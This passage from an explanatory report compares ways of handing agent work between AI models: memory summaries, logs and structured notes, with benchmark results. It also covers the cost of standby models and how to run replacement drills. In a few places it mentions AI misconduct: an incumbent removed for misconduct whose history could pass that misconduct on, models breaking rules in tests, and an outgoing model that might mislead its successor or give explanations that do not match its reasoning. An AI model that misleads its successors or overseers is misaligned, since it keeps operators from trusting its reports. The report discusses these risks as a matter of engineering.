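A summary keeps facts, such as which products the agent has bought and how much money is left, but removes most of the examples of how the previous model worked. This helps a strong model that replaces a weak one, because it no longer has the weak model's habits to copy, but hurts a weak model that would have gained from copying a strong one. When Qwen 4B replaced Qwen 27B, summaries cut the score from 28.6 to 14.7. Some of that loss may come from useful facts that the summaries left out, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

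Summaries did not fully protect the strong models, which still did worse than when they had handled every session themselves. In an exception to the general pattern, DeepSeek did better on a small set of physics problems with Qwen 4B's history than with its own, possibly because it hit the limit on answer length in 6.3% of sessions instead of 15.2%.

An emergency fallback is often weaker than the model it replaces, so it should usually receive the full history if its context window is large enough. In a planned upgrade, the new model is normally stronger and should probably receive summaries instead. It can write these itself from the logs, even if the old model is no longer available.

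### Switching back after an outage

In an outage, work may pass from a strong model to a weak one and then back again. Choi and colleagues designed a method called DASH (Direction- and Authorship-aware Summarization of History) for repeated changes of this kind. DASH gives the history unchanged to a weaker model taking over, but when a stronger model takes over, it summarises only the sessions that the weaker model handled.

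Suppose the main model works on Monday and Tuesday, a weaker fallback covers an outage on Wednesday, and the main model returns on Thursday. The fallback gets the full record of the first two days. On Thursday, the main model gets that full record and a summary of Wednesday, which covers what the fallback did but leaves out its weaker methods.

The researchers tested DASH in 16 combinations, using four pairs of models on the shopping and travel tasks and starting with either the stronger or the weaker model. DASH scored higher than the full history in all 16, and higher than a simpler method, which summarises every session whenever a stronger model takes over, in 11. With the two Qwen models on the shopping tasks, starting with the stronger one, the full history scored 45.6%, the simpler method 39.5% and DASH 50.3%. Each score comes from a single run and some of the gaps are below one point,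 so the advantage over the simpler method is less certain than the advantage over the full history.

To use DASH, a team has to know which model handled each session and which model is better at the work. It can find the first in a gateway's log and the second by running its regression suite. Ability may be the wrong criterion if the organisation removed the incumbent for misconduct. A full record would then give the successor examples of the misconduct, so it seems safer to pass on only a summary, even if the successor is the weaker model, and keep the full record for investigators. A clean memory does not guarantee good conduct, since models with identical memories broke rules at different rates in the tests by Kang and colleagues.

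### When the provider hides the reasoning

Choi and colleagues could not test current Claude, GPT or Gemini models as agents, because their standard APIs do not expose raw reasoning. The effects of a handover from one of these models to another company's model therefore have to be inferred.

The closest evidence comes from the condition in which the researchers removed the reasoning but kept the actions, results and final answers, which is roughly what a customer of a closed model has in its logs. When Qwen 4B replaced Qwen 27B, the score fell from 28.6 to 12.5, slightly below the result with summaries. If closed models behave similarly, a weaker fallback from another company will lose much of the benefit of a strong model's history, even if the customer has saved everything it could see. A stronger successor would lose little, because removing a weak model's reasoning changed the scores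 by less than two points.

The loss could well be smaller in practice, because providers offer summaries of the reasoning and a good commercial fallback probably depends less on examples than a small model like Qwen 4B does.

A team can reduce this risk by having the agent record its decisions, the options it rejected and the checks it made in a file that the organisation owns. The agent has to do this as it works, because nobody can question the model after a sudden shutdown. The file will still have gaps, as Goyal and Ray's models left out facts even when their only task was to take notes. The explanations in the file also may not match the reasoning that led to the model's decisions.

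Some knowledge will never be in the memory file because the model doesn't need to write it down. The old model may handle an unusual refund correctly every time because of its training, while its replacement may get it wrong with the same notes. Logs of such cases are more useful than any explanation, since the team can turn them into regression tests and find the mistake before a customer does.

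## What happens to unfinished work when another model takes over?

Suppose a coding agent is fixing a billing program that rejects refunds on orders paid with two cards. It has found the faulty function and rewritten half of it, but one test still fails. The provider then withdraws the model. The half-finished code is on disk, but the reasons for each change may be recorded only in the session log, or not at all. The organisation has to decide whether the successor should continue from the existing code or start again, and how much to tell it about the work so far.

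### What the successor can receive

- **Files only.** The successor gets the original task and the half-edited program, with no explanation of the edits.
- **The full log.** It also gets the commands the first model ran, their output and whatever reasoning the provider reveals.
- **A summary.** A model condenses the log into a page or so of prose.
- **Structured notes.** These cover the same ground in a form with fixed fields.

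*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) presents a form completed partly by ordinary software and partly by the outgoing model. The software fills in what it can check, such as the files changed, the last test command and its result. The model adds its understanding of the problem, what it has done, what it is unsure of, what might need undoing and what to do next. For the billing program, the notes would name the failing test and might warn that the change could affect refunds to a single card. The fields filled in by software are more dependable, especially if the outgoing model has a reason to mislead its successor.

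### How much a handover saves

KC and Budathoki compared these four kinds of handover on 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems reported in open-source Python projects. Each problem comes with tests that a correct fix must pass. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B began each task, and the researchers interrupted it after its first edit to the program, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. Not every run reached the last stage, so this produced 181 interruption points. Three successors (Qwen itself, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2) then resumed from every point with each kind of handover, for a total of 2,172 takeovers.

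The table gives the share of tasks solved and the median number of steps per takeover. A step is one action by the model or one result from a tool.

| Successor | Files only | Full log | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4%, 99 steps | 52.5%, 41 steps | 51.4%, 53 steps | 50.8%, 55 steps |
| Gemma | 42.5%, 49 steps | 49.2%, 21 steps | 44.2%, 33 steps | 43.6%, 39 steps |
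| Devstral | 34.3%, 175 steps | 49.2%, 73 steps | 43.6%, 123 steps | 44.8%, 125 steps |

Any record of the earlier work cut the median number of steps, by between 20% and 59%. The savings look smaller when each run is compared with the files-only run from the same interruption point. On that comparison, the 95% interval for the savings is 42% to 50% for Qwen with the full log, but 1% to 18% for Gemma with structured notes. The gains in tasks solved were less consistent. The full log helped all three successors, while summaries and structured notes clearly helped only Devstral.

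The files-only scores overstate how well successors continued unfinished work, because at 61 of the 181 interruption points Qwen had already fixed the problem and the successor only had to leave the fix alone. A successor that did nothing would have scored 34%, almost exactly what Devstral scored. Devstral completed 15 of the 110 tasks that still needed work, but it broke 14 of the 61 finished ones. With a summary, it broke only one. A short note that the work is done and the tests pass may therefore help more than a long explanation of how the agent did it.

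The three successors each solved between 13.6% and 23.6% of the 110 unfinished tasks from the files alone. With the kind of handover that worked best for each, they solved between 23.6% and 28.2%. Most of the tasks therefore stayed unsolved with every kind of handover.

No format was best on every task. On one task, only the successor with the full log succeeded, and on another, only the one with structured notes, which had recorded the relevant test and a doubt about the partial fix. On a third, the structured notes left the test results unclear and the successor failed, while the successors with the log and the summary both solved the task. Prompts with the full log had a median length of 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 for either kind of notes, and a log of a whole night's work would be far longer. It seems sensible to put the notes in the prompt and leave the log on disk,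 where the successor can search it.

### When a stronger model takes over

The successors in that experiment were all fairly small models. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson et al., 2026) studied handoffs between models of clearly different ability. The researchers, at Amazon's cloud division, paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. They used all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and switched models in both directions at seven points. The earliest point was the step by which 5% of the first model's solo runs on tasks of similar difficulty had ended, and the latest was the step by which half had ended. The study included 58,000 runs, counting those in which one model worked alone.

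The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. Each column includes only tasks still running at the switch, so the same model's score differs between columns.

| The successor receives | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it starts again) | 79.2 | 83.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| Files only | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| Files and the first model's summary | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
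| Files and the full log | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |

When Opus continued from Haiku's log, it solved 69.2% of tasks at an average cost of $1.61. If it had started again from the original files, it would have solved 79.2% at an average cost of $0.90, including the $0.18 already spent on Haiku's abandoned work. Ganz and colleagues calculated the restart figures from separate runs of the two models on the same tasks, which is a fair substitute because a restart uses nothing from the first attempt.

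On average, Haiku took about 47 steps before the switch, and Opus then needed about 27 more, only four fewer than the 31 it took from scratch. Opus also had to process Haiku's long log at each step, which more than doubled the price of a step, from about 2.3 cents to 5.3 cents.

For the GPT pair, continuing cost $0.36 per task, compared with $0.51 for restarting. But restarting solved 16 more tasks in every hundred, so each extra task solved cost a little under a dollar, which most organisations would pay to have a bug fixed.

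A weaker model's log can contain wrong guesses and dead ends, and a stronger successor may follow them, much as successors inherited habits in the memory experiments. The way the log is presented may be part of the problem, since Ganz and colleagues inserted it into the conversation as if the successor had done the work itself. But telling Opus that a different model had done the work raised the score only from 69.3% to 70.5%.

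A bigger change is to store the log in a file instead of in the conversation. *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. When Kimi K3, a strong model from Moonshot AI, took over from the smaller Qwen3.8-27B late in a task, it solved 37.2% of tasks with the log in its conversation and 50.4% with the log in a file. Kimi solved 73.5% when it did the whole task itself, so using a file recovered only part of the loss.

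This may help explain why the full log was useful in KC and Budathoki's experiment. In their prompt, they described the log as another agent's history and told the successor to check it before relying on it. Their successors also had less ability to lose, because none was far stronger than the model that wrote the log.

### When a weaker model takes over

The log helped when the successor was the weaker model, as an emergency fallback often is. Haiku solved 54.6% of tasks alone, 60.9% with Opus's files and 65.6% with both the files and the log. Opus would have solved 75.8% without the switch. Passing on the log also cut the cost from $0.59 to $0.51 a task, because Haiku repeated less of Opus's investigation. Luna gained in the same way from Sol's files and log.

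The two directions differ because inherited work helps only if it is better than what the successor would have produced. Opus's log contains a diagnosis that Haiku might never have reached, while Haiku's log mostly gives Opus a worse starting point than the original problem. The same pattern holds for the files, where unfinished edits from the weaker model lowered the stronger one's score by four to seven points, while edits from the stronger model raised the weaker one's by six to twelve.

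A summary by Opus worked about as well as its full log. But Opus cannot write a summary after a sudden shutdown, and when Haiku summarised the log instead, the score was 63.7%. An organisation that expects to lose a model suddenly should therefore save the log continuously.

Both models in each of these pairs came from the same provider. Li and colleagues tested handoffs between models from different companies and found a broadly similar asymmetry. Qwen solved only 29.2% of the DeepSWE tasks alone, but 69.9% when it took over from Kimi about a third of the way through with the full log in its conversation. It solved 56.6% with the log in a file, although that format had worked better for a strong successor.

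The log was less clearly useful when Qwen took over from GPT-5.6 Sol. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI hides Sol's full reasoning, whereas Kimi's is visible, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

Qwen also did better when it took over from Sol later, solving 55% to 57% of the tasks from the early point and 66% to 67% from three-quarters of the way through. In one task, the program could not handle file paths that contained spaces inside quotation marks. Qwen left this bug in place when it took over at 45% of Sol's usual run. By 60%, Sol had already fixed the bug, and Qwen finished the task.

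Engineers can choose when to make a planned replacement, but not when an outage forces one. Li and colleagues found that a handoff to a weaker model tends to succeed once there is a substantial first version, a test has shown what still fails, and the remaining work is confined to a small part of the program. When they asked the strong models to decide when to hand over, Kimi never did so in 113 tasks, GLM-5.3 did so six times, and Sol did so every time but saved little money. An engineer or a separate program should probably make that decision instead.

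### Whether to continue or start again

A stronger successor should normally start again from a clean copy of the files if the task is short and the earlier work can be undone. If a restart would take too long, it should keep the edited files and receive little or none of the log in its prompt. A weaker successor should keep the edited files and receive the full log.

The harness needs to save a copy of the files at the start of the task and at every switch, so that either choice remains possible. When the main model returns after an outage, it can resume from its own last version if the fallback's edits are poor.

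The rule for stronger successors has exceptions. When Sol took over from Qwen early in the DeepSWE tasks, with the log in a file, it solved 70.8%, slightly more than the 68.1% it solved alone. Ganz and colleagues also tried tasks that require long web searches. On these, Sol recovered 96% of its advantage over Luna after inheriting Luna's log, because a stronger model can still use the facts a weaker one has found. Even there, continuing cost more than restarting.

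The rule for weaker successors also depends on the task. In conversations where the user revealed the requirements one at a time, Haiku kept only 31% of Opus's advantage after taking over. Opus had worked without knowing the full problem, and Haiku had to produce the final answer. A fallback model in customer service may often have to do the same, taking over before the customer has explained the whole problem.

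SWE-bench Verified probably makes restarting look easier than it would be in practice. Most of its tasks would take a programmer less than an hour, so a restart discards little work. For a database migration that has been running all night, the lost time could matter more than the difference in quality. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also cites research showing that the benchmark's tests accept some incorrect fixes and that some tasks give away their solutions. If the task description contains the answer, a strong model loses nothing by starting again.

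None of these experiments involved irreversible actions. A programmer can discard a bad edit, but an agent that has paid 40 of 100 refunds cannot start again without paying some customers twice. Its successor has to continue from where it stopped, and should get the list of completed payments from the payment system rather than the agent's notes, because the last entry in the notes may describe a payment that the agent had not yet made.

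### Codebases that agents write and maintain

A successor may also inherit a program that another model has written and changed for months. The unfinished work then includes shortcuts, untested cases and missed requirements throughout the code. In 2026, researchers began to measure in experiments whether such code is harder to work on.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the contents of selected functions from existing programs and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only versions that passed the existing tests. The same model then tried to solve a further problem, once with the agent's version of the functions and once with the original human version. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, it solved fewer problems with the agent's code, and the largest drop was 13.1 points.

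The clearest warning sign that a task would fail was a change in how the inherited code checked its inputs or handled errors. For instance, an agent's function might return an empty value where the human version would stop with an error. Existing tests may not detect the difference, but later code can depend on it. Standard measures of the inherited code's length and complexity did not predict which tasks would fail.

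Pan and colleagues gave agents three maintenance tasks in a row, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. They ran each task after the first twice, once on code with the developers' earlier changes and once on code with the agent's own. The share of tasks the agents solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work.

Most of this loss came from mistakes left over from earlier tasks. In 68% of cases, the agent's code already failed tests from an earlier task when it started the next one, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, the researchers found no measurable disadvantage. The agents could not see these tests, so a company that runs its whole test suite after every change should catch many of the same mistakes sooner.

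Code that passes its tests can still cause failures later. In one project, an agent made a program work with Python 3 by correcting only the code its task used, whereas the developer had made one change that covered the whole file. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Code added later relied on the developer's broader change, and 8 of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version.

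Patel and colleagues found a loss with code that passes its tests, but Pan and colleagues did not. This may be because Patel and colleagues gave the agents further work on the functions they had just rewritten. In 39% of Pan and colleagues' later tasks, the developers changed no file that their earlier patches had touched, so any weakness in the agent's code had less chance to matter. The models also differed, and both teams ran each case only once.

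Neither experiment replaced the model. Pan and colleagues started every task in a fresh session, so the agent, much like a successor, had no memory of writing the code, but it still had the same tendencies. In another of their examples, an agent found faulty code it had written earlier for splitting text into lines and copied it into a new function. A different model might have noticed the fault or copied it too.

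Two studies of real projects found that people made most of the changes to agents' code after it was accepted. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) attributes about 83% of these changes to people. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) attributes 87.7% to people, or 83.7% if changes that name an agent as co-author count as the agent's. People can evidently work on such code, but these shares do not measure how long the work took or how well people understood the code. The first study also found that people and agents changed agent-written files less often than human-written ones. This could mean that the files worked well, or that developers avoided code they found hard to follow.

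People have also stayed closely involved in these projects, so the projects are a poor guide to a codebase that only an agent has worked on closely. Code also varies between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares 37,623 proposed code changes by five commercial agents and by people, and follows the accepted ones for 90 days. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from the people.

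None of these five studies measures whether a different model, or an engineer new to the project, can take over a codebase that one agent has written and maintained for months. Patel and colleagues left out human maintainers because including them would have meant recruiting many developers. Pan and colleagues state that they did not study agents building on another agent's work. An organisation that lets one agent maintain its software alone therefore has no published failure rate or cost to use when planning for the loss of that agent's model.

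## What does it cost to keep a second model ready?

An organisation pays for a second model all year but may need it for only a few days, or never. The cost depends mainly on how fast the second model has to take over and how much work it must then handle.

### Cold, warm and hot standby

Engineers call a backup cold, warm or hot depending on how much they still have to do before it can work. The terms apply both to a hosted model, which a provider runs, and to an open-weight model that an organisation runs itself on GPUs, the processors large models need.

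| Level | Hosted model | Self-hosted model | Likely time to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | The organisation has chosen a model but has no approved account | It has the weights but no GPUs to run them | Days or weeks |
| Warm | It has an approved account, tested prompts and adequate rate limits | It has the weights on disk and GPUs it can free | Minutes to a day |
| Hot | The model has reserved capacity or already handles some live work | The model is loaded and answering test requests | Seconds or minutes |

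A backup model can't take over a task until everything it needs for that task is ready. For example, if the security department hasn't approved a provider for customer data, an agent can't use that provider's model for refunds, even if the prompts are good.

| What must stay current | Cold | Warm | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and security approval | Licence and terms checked | Approval for the agent's real data | The same |
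| Capacity | None | Rate limits or GPUs for the critical work | Capacity for the full load |
| Prompts and settings | The main model's version saved | A version for the fallback, updated with the main one | The same, already in use |
| Regression tests | Cases saved | Regular runs on the fallback | Regular runs and checks of live answers |
| Search indexes | Original text saved | A second index if the embedding model could disappear too | The same, updated continuously |
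| Staff practice | Written instructions | People who have made the switch recently | People who can spot and reverse an automatic switch |

Contracts and approvals can take weeks to arrange but cost little to maintain, so they are a sensible place to start.

### Start-up times for self-hosted models

An organisation that already has the GPUs can start an open-weight model within minutes. In *InstantInfer*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) measured start-up times of about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for those with around 70 billion and 300 seconds for those with more than 400 billion. Their own system started models up to 7.2 times faster.

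Startup time also depends on the software that runs the model. With the popular program vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model took 107 seconds to start, including 58 seconds to load the model itself. With another program, SGLang, it took 141 seconds. In *Bench360* (2025), the program TGI took more than 260 seconds on one type of GPU, while LMDeploy was much faster.

Software updates can change how long a model takes to start. In *Breaking the Ice*, Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026) found that the start-up time of one small model varied more than fourfold across nine releases of vLLM. They timed a 3-billion-parameter model at 20 seconds, excluding the time to start a container or fetch the model over a network. A team should therefore time the whole process on its own machines and repeat the test after updates.

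All these figures assume that GPUs are available. A company that uses its GPUs for work it can postpone, such as overnight reports, can have a warm standby at almost no extra cost. A company that keeps GPUs only for emergencies pays for them all year, which would come to about $210,000 for eight GPUs at an assumed $3 an hour each.

### Engineering and testing

To add a hosted fallback, a team has to connect the second provider, adapt the prompts and get security approval. Suppose this takes an engineer 20 days at $800 a day, or $16,000. If the team has to redo the work every two years, the cost is $8,000 a year. Some of this isn't extra, because providers retire models about once a year and the team would have to prepare a successor anyway.

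Tests are a recurring cost. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, for a faster service that costs more than standard processing. If a suite has 300 cases, and each uses 50,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, one run costs

*300 × (0.05 × $8 + 0.005 × $40) = $180*

or $9,360 a year if the team runs it weekly. People cost more. Two days a month spent reading failed cases and updating the fallback's prompts would come to $19,200 a year at the same daily rate. The total for this warm standby is about $37,000 a year, with no reserved capacity.

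### Reserved capacity

A hosted fallback needs no start-up time, but its provider may not have enough capacity for the rush of traffic when a rival fails. Customers can reserve capacity, usually at a high price.

OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* covers models up to GPT-5.5. One unit of GPT-5.4 costs $300 a day, for at least 30 days, and allows 50,000 tokens a minute, with each output token counted as six. A call with 20,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens uses 26,000 tokens of the allowance, so one unit can't quite handle two such calls a minute. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* lets customers reserve an amount of spending per minute. OpenAI deducts their use from that amount at list prices and charges the normal rate for anything above it.

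Microsoft sells capacity in units that customers can use for any supported model. Finout, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, gives a list price of $1 per unit per hour for worldwide deployments, with a minimum of 15 units for the latest models. On Amazon's Bedrock model service, the minimum is 100,000 input and 10,000 output tokens a minute, for one or three months, according to AWS's *Service tiers for optimizing performance and cost*.

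| Reservation | Cost of a year at list price |
|---|---|
| One unit of GPT-5.4 | $109,500 |
| One unit of GPT-5.5 | $273,750 |
| $2 a minute of GPT-5.6 (OpenAI's example) | $1,051,200 |
| 15 Microsoft units, without a discount | $131,400 |
| Bedrock minimum | Arranged with AWS |

These are the costs of capacity that sits idle all year. A company that sends routine work to its fallback wastes only the capacity it doesn't use. Discounts can also lower the cost. In an older example from Microsoft, a monthly commitment cut the price of a GPT-4o unit to $260 a month, about a third of the cost at the hourly rate above. At that price, 15 units would cost $46,800 a year.

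Microsoft's *Provisioned throughput billing and cost management (classic)* explains that customers pay for deployed throughput units whether or not they use them, and can't pause them. A Microsoft "reservation" lowers the price but doesn't guarantee capacity. A customer that loses one model can use its units for another that Microsoft hosts, but once it has deleted the old deployment, there may be no capacity left for the new one.

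Reserved capacity can also fail. AWS aims for 99.5% uptime, which allows 43.8 hours of downtime a year. OpenAI promises 99.9% for Scale Tier, which allows 8.8 hours of downtime, and the same for Fast mode, which needs no advance purchase. But Fast mode shares its rate limits with OpenAI's other services, and if a customer's traffic rises too quickly, OpenAI may move the excess to standard processing. OpenAI describes this as rare, but an automatic switch from another provider would cause that kind of rise.

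### Lost caches, discounts and capability

Switching to a fallback model means losing the prompt cache. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Fast mode, cached input costs a tenth as much as new input. If 1,000 sessions each have a history of 100,000 tokens, the switch adds about $720, and the company may pay a similar amount when it switches back.

The effect on capacity is more serious. AWS counts new input and text written to the cache against a Bedrock reservation, so all 100 million tokens would count at once. The smallest reservation would need almost 17 hours to process them. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Reserved Tier available now for Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), the excess goes to the ordinary pay-as-you-go service, but that service may be crowded during an outage. A team can reduce the initial load by moving urgent sessions first.

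A company may also lose a volume discount if it divides its spending between two providers. If it spends $500,000 a year and would lose a 10% discount by moving some work elsewhere, the second provider costs it $50,000 a year before any testing. This is a reason to keep the second model ready but send it little regular work.

Lost capability can be the largest cost. Suppose an agent produces $20,000 of value a day, and its team avoids the main model's special features so that every request will also work on the fallback. If this makes the agent only 1% less valuable, the loss is $200 a day, or $73,000 a year. It would be cheaper for this team to use those features and maintain separate settings for the fallback.

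### When a standby pays for itself

A standby is worth buying if it costs less than the losses it prevents. For a long suspension, the break-even cost is

*break-even cost per year = suspensions per year × loss per day × days saved*

Suppose a business loses $20,000 for every day its agent is out of action. It expects one long suspension every three years, and a standby would let it switch in one day instead of ten:

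*1/3 × $20,000 × (10 − 1) = $60,000 a year*

The warm standby described above would pay for itself at $37,000 a year, but one with a single reserved unit of GPT-5.4 would not, because the unit alone costs $109,500.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. The frequency of suspensions is the hardest to estimate, because the one in June 2026 was the first of its kind. The length of a suspension also matters, because if the main model returns before a slow switch would have finished, the business saves only the days between the fast switch and the model's return.

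| Change to the example | Break-even cost per year |
|---|---|
| None | $60,000 |
| One suspension every ten years | $18,000 |
| The model returns after three days | $13,300 |
| The fallback preserves only 80% of the value | $48,000 |
| The business loses $2,000 a day | $6,000 |

A second model also saves money during short outages if the router switches automatically. A team that takes a day to switch would save nothing in a three-hour outage. In the earlier illustration, a second provider behind a gateway cut downtime from 43.8 hours a year to about 13. At $20,000 a day, avoiding those 30 hours of downtime is worth about $25,000 a year. The real saving is probably smaller, because staff can often do the delayed work later the same day.

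### The case against a second model

Thoughtworks doubts that automatic failover between models is always worthwhile. It accepts that the method could work, but warns of extra complexity and engineering work, and of differences between the models' outputs. A team would need to test its system continuously with every model it might use. Each additional model adds to this testing but brings less benefit than the one before. In the earlier calculation, a third provider saved only 11 minutes a year.

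A simpler service may be better value than a second model. If a refund agent fails, for example, the company could show customers a form, approve small refunds by fixed rules and queue the rest for staff. Suppose this preserves half the agent's value, cutting the daily loss from $20,000 to $10,000. With one ten-day stoppage every three years, the simpler service saves about $33,000 a year on its own. It also lowers the break-even cost of a warm standby from $60,000 to $30,000, so the $37,000 standby would cost more than it saves. Unlike a second model, the simpler service also works when the gateway fails or every provider is down.

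But this option suits some tasks much better than others. A refund can wait for a person, but there is no simple version of an agent that migrates databases overnight, so the choice is between another model, a programmer and a delay.

Companies that sell alternatives tend to make the strongest case for redundancy. In *The case for keeping your AI options open*, Dunham (2026) reports the views of Michael Pelosi of Cohere, which sells models that compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Pelosi argues that a business should control its own off switch, and cites the Fable 5 suspension as a warning. This argument supports an open-weight model more than a second hosted one, since another provider can also withdraw its model.

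IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty*, based on a survey of 1,000 executives from February to April 2026, claims that organisations with the most control over their AI protect 55% more of their operating profit from disruption. IBM sells Sovereign Core, a product for this purpose. The 55% figure doesn't show how much a second model is worth, because it comes from estimates of avoided downtime and "control" covers data, computers and applications as well as models.

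IBM's advice is more cautious than that headline. It recommends tested alternatives for critical systems such as fraud detection, and modular designs and data rights for less critical ones such as customer service. It accepts dependence on one supplier for services that are easy to replace, such as transcription and translation. The break-even formula implies something similar, since the loss per day differs so much between these systems.

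### Whether firms with several providers can switch

Many firms already pay for more than one company's models. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, published by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, cites data on about 1,000 medium and large companies. Around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% must have used both.

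A firm with two AI suppliers may still be unable to replace one with the other. It might use OpenAI's models for customer service and Anthropic's for programming, but have no prompts or tests ready for moving either job to the other supplier. In IBM's survey, 73% of executives reported a strategy with at least two AI vendors, and 71% said it would be difficult to switch their main vendor or model, so at least 44% gave both answers. IBM also found that deliberate risk reduction ranked last among the reasons firms have several vendors, behind causes such as organisational fragmentation and regional rules.

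Critical systems appear especially hard to move. In IBM's survey, 57% of executives said that replacing a core model would require a complete rebuild or major work to separate it from other systems, and 56% said that moving core AI systems to a different vendor would take at least six months. Of the executives who had switched or tried to switch vendors in the previous two years, 75% found it difficult.

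*Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core* (Flanigan, 2026) reports a January and February survey of 542 US executives and other decision-makers by Zapier, which sells software for connecting applications to various AI models. 89% of respondents believed they could change AI vendors within four weeks, and 13% thought they could do it in a day. But two-thirds had already tried to migrate, and 58% of that group said the attempt had failed or needed much more effort than expected. The published figures don't separate failures from difficult successes.

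Only 6% of Zapier's respondents said they could stop using their main AI vendor without interruption. The question was about losing the vendor's services, so the result doesn't measure how many firms could move to another vendor.

The two surveys probably disagree about timing because Zapier asked about changing vendors in general, which could mean replacing a writing assistant, while IBM asked about core systems and surveyed mostly large, complex companies. Zapier and IBM both benefit if customers worry about dependence, and both relied on what executives said about their own firms. The reports from people who had tried to switch are still better evidence than the forecasts, and most of those people had trouble in both surveys. Many firms with several vendors probably have the contracts for a warm standby but lack the prompts and tests.

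### The effect on people's skills

A dependable second model also gives a company less reason to keep people who can do the work themselves. If the router switches models automatically, staff lose access only briefly and can wait until it returns. Managers may then see little point in training people to do the work or keeping the manual procedures up to date.

The loss of skill would matter most when both models fail, or when the company distrusts both because they make the same mistakes. It would also distort the break-even calculation, because the standby would look like a better investment as the company became more dependent on AI. Suppose staff can at first do half the agent's work by hand, so a stoppage costs $10,000 a day and a standby is worth $30,000 a year. After several years without practice, they can do only a quarter of it. A stoppage then costs $15,000 a day, and the standby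 is worth $45,000 a year by the same formula.

How quickly people lose these skills varies by job, and the figures above are only an illustration. IBM advises companies to keep the expertise they need to change suppliers for critical systems, and to practise working with reduced AI service. This practice doesn't have to cost much. If four employees each spent one day a quarter handling refunds without a model, at $400 a day each, the company would pay $6,400 a year and still get some refunds processed on those days. That is less than the weekly test runs cost in the earlier example.

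## What does a replacement drill test, and how is it run?

A replacement drill tests whether an organisation can change models on a working day, with its current accounts, staff and unfinished work. A regression suite misses much of this. A fallback model can pass every test even though the live agent's key for it has expired, because the engineer who runs the suite uses a different key. The account may allow a few test requests a minute but not a full day's traffic. The fallback model may also be unable to open cases that the previous model left half finished.

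Staff also need the authority to switch, and many banks may not have settled who has it. A Wolters Kluwer study found most banks unprepared to stop a malfunctioning model or report its failure (Crosman, 2026, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*). Such a bank could spend hours deciding on a change that its router can make in seconds. At ZenBusiness, which helps people set up small companies, the team that runs the model gateway also owns the recovery mechanism, which the company's *Mitigating LLM Outages* calls the "Big Red Button". This should save some time because the people who notice the failure can also act on it.

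### Four levels of drill

A team can start with drills that put no customers at risk and withdraw the current system only after its replacement has done well in them.

| Level | What the successor does | What the drill adds | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Handles recorded cases | Real requests in their usual proportions | Live data and time pressure |
| Shadow traffic | Answers copies of live requests, but nobody uses the answers | Capacity and access to current data | The effects of its actions |
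| Partial switch | Handles a share of the real work | Real actions and customers' reactions | Life without the incumbent |
| Full withdrawal | Handles everything for a set time | Handoffs, staff and the authority to switch | Anything that takes longer than the drill |

Replays take little effort to run, but they are harder to use with agents because the successor may look up an order that the incumbent never opened, and the recording has no result for that call. The team can handle this by giving the successor a test copy of the order database. If the team instead counts only the cases in which both models took the same steps, the successor will look better than it is.

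With shadow traffic, the successor needs a dummy version of any tool that changes something, such as one that issues refunds. Otherwise, customers will be refunded twice. The company also pays for both models to do the same work. In a partial switch, the team should assign customers, rather than single messages, to the successor so that no conversation alternates between two models.

To simulate a full withdrawal, the team should revoke the agent's key or block the provider's address. If an engineer changes the router's settings instead, the drill doesn't test whether the software detects that the model is gone.

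### A drill on a refund agent

Suppose a retailer's agent handles 50 refund requests an hour, and the company withdraws the agent's model from 10:00 to 14:00 on a Tuesday. These figures are invented.

The drill covers refunds of up to $200, and staff handle larger ones. It includes every program that depends on the current AI system, such as one that summarises long conversations for the agent. The engineer who built the fallback may watch but not help, because she might be on holiday when the company needs the fallback.

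The team writes down a stopping rule in advance. The drill ends if any customer is about to receive a second payment, or if staff find more than five mistakes in the successor's first 50 decisions. The incumbent normally gets 4% of decisions wrong. A successor with the same error rate would exceed the mistake limit by chance in about one in 70 drills, while one with a 20% error rate would exceed it about 95% of the time. A successor with a 10% error rate would exceed it only 38% of the time, so the limit reliably detects a large drop in accuracy but often misses a smaller one. The team also needs people ready to take over the queue, because if it were removing the incumbent for misconduct, it could not go back to that model.

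Just before 10:00, the team saves a copy of the open cases, the incumbent agent's notes, the settings and the list of completed payments. The team can then compare the successor's work with this starting point and later try other successors on the same cases. The incumbent isn't given a chance to write handover notes, because it wouldn't have one in a sudden suspension. Each refund carries its case number, and the payment system rejects a second payment with the same number.

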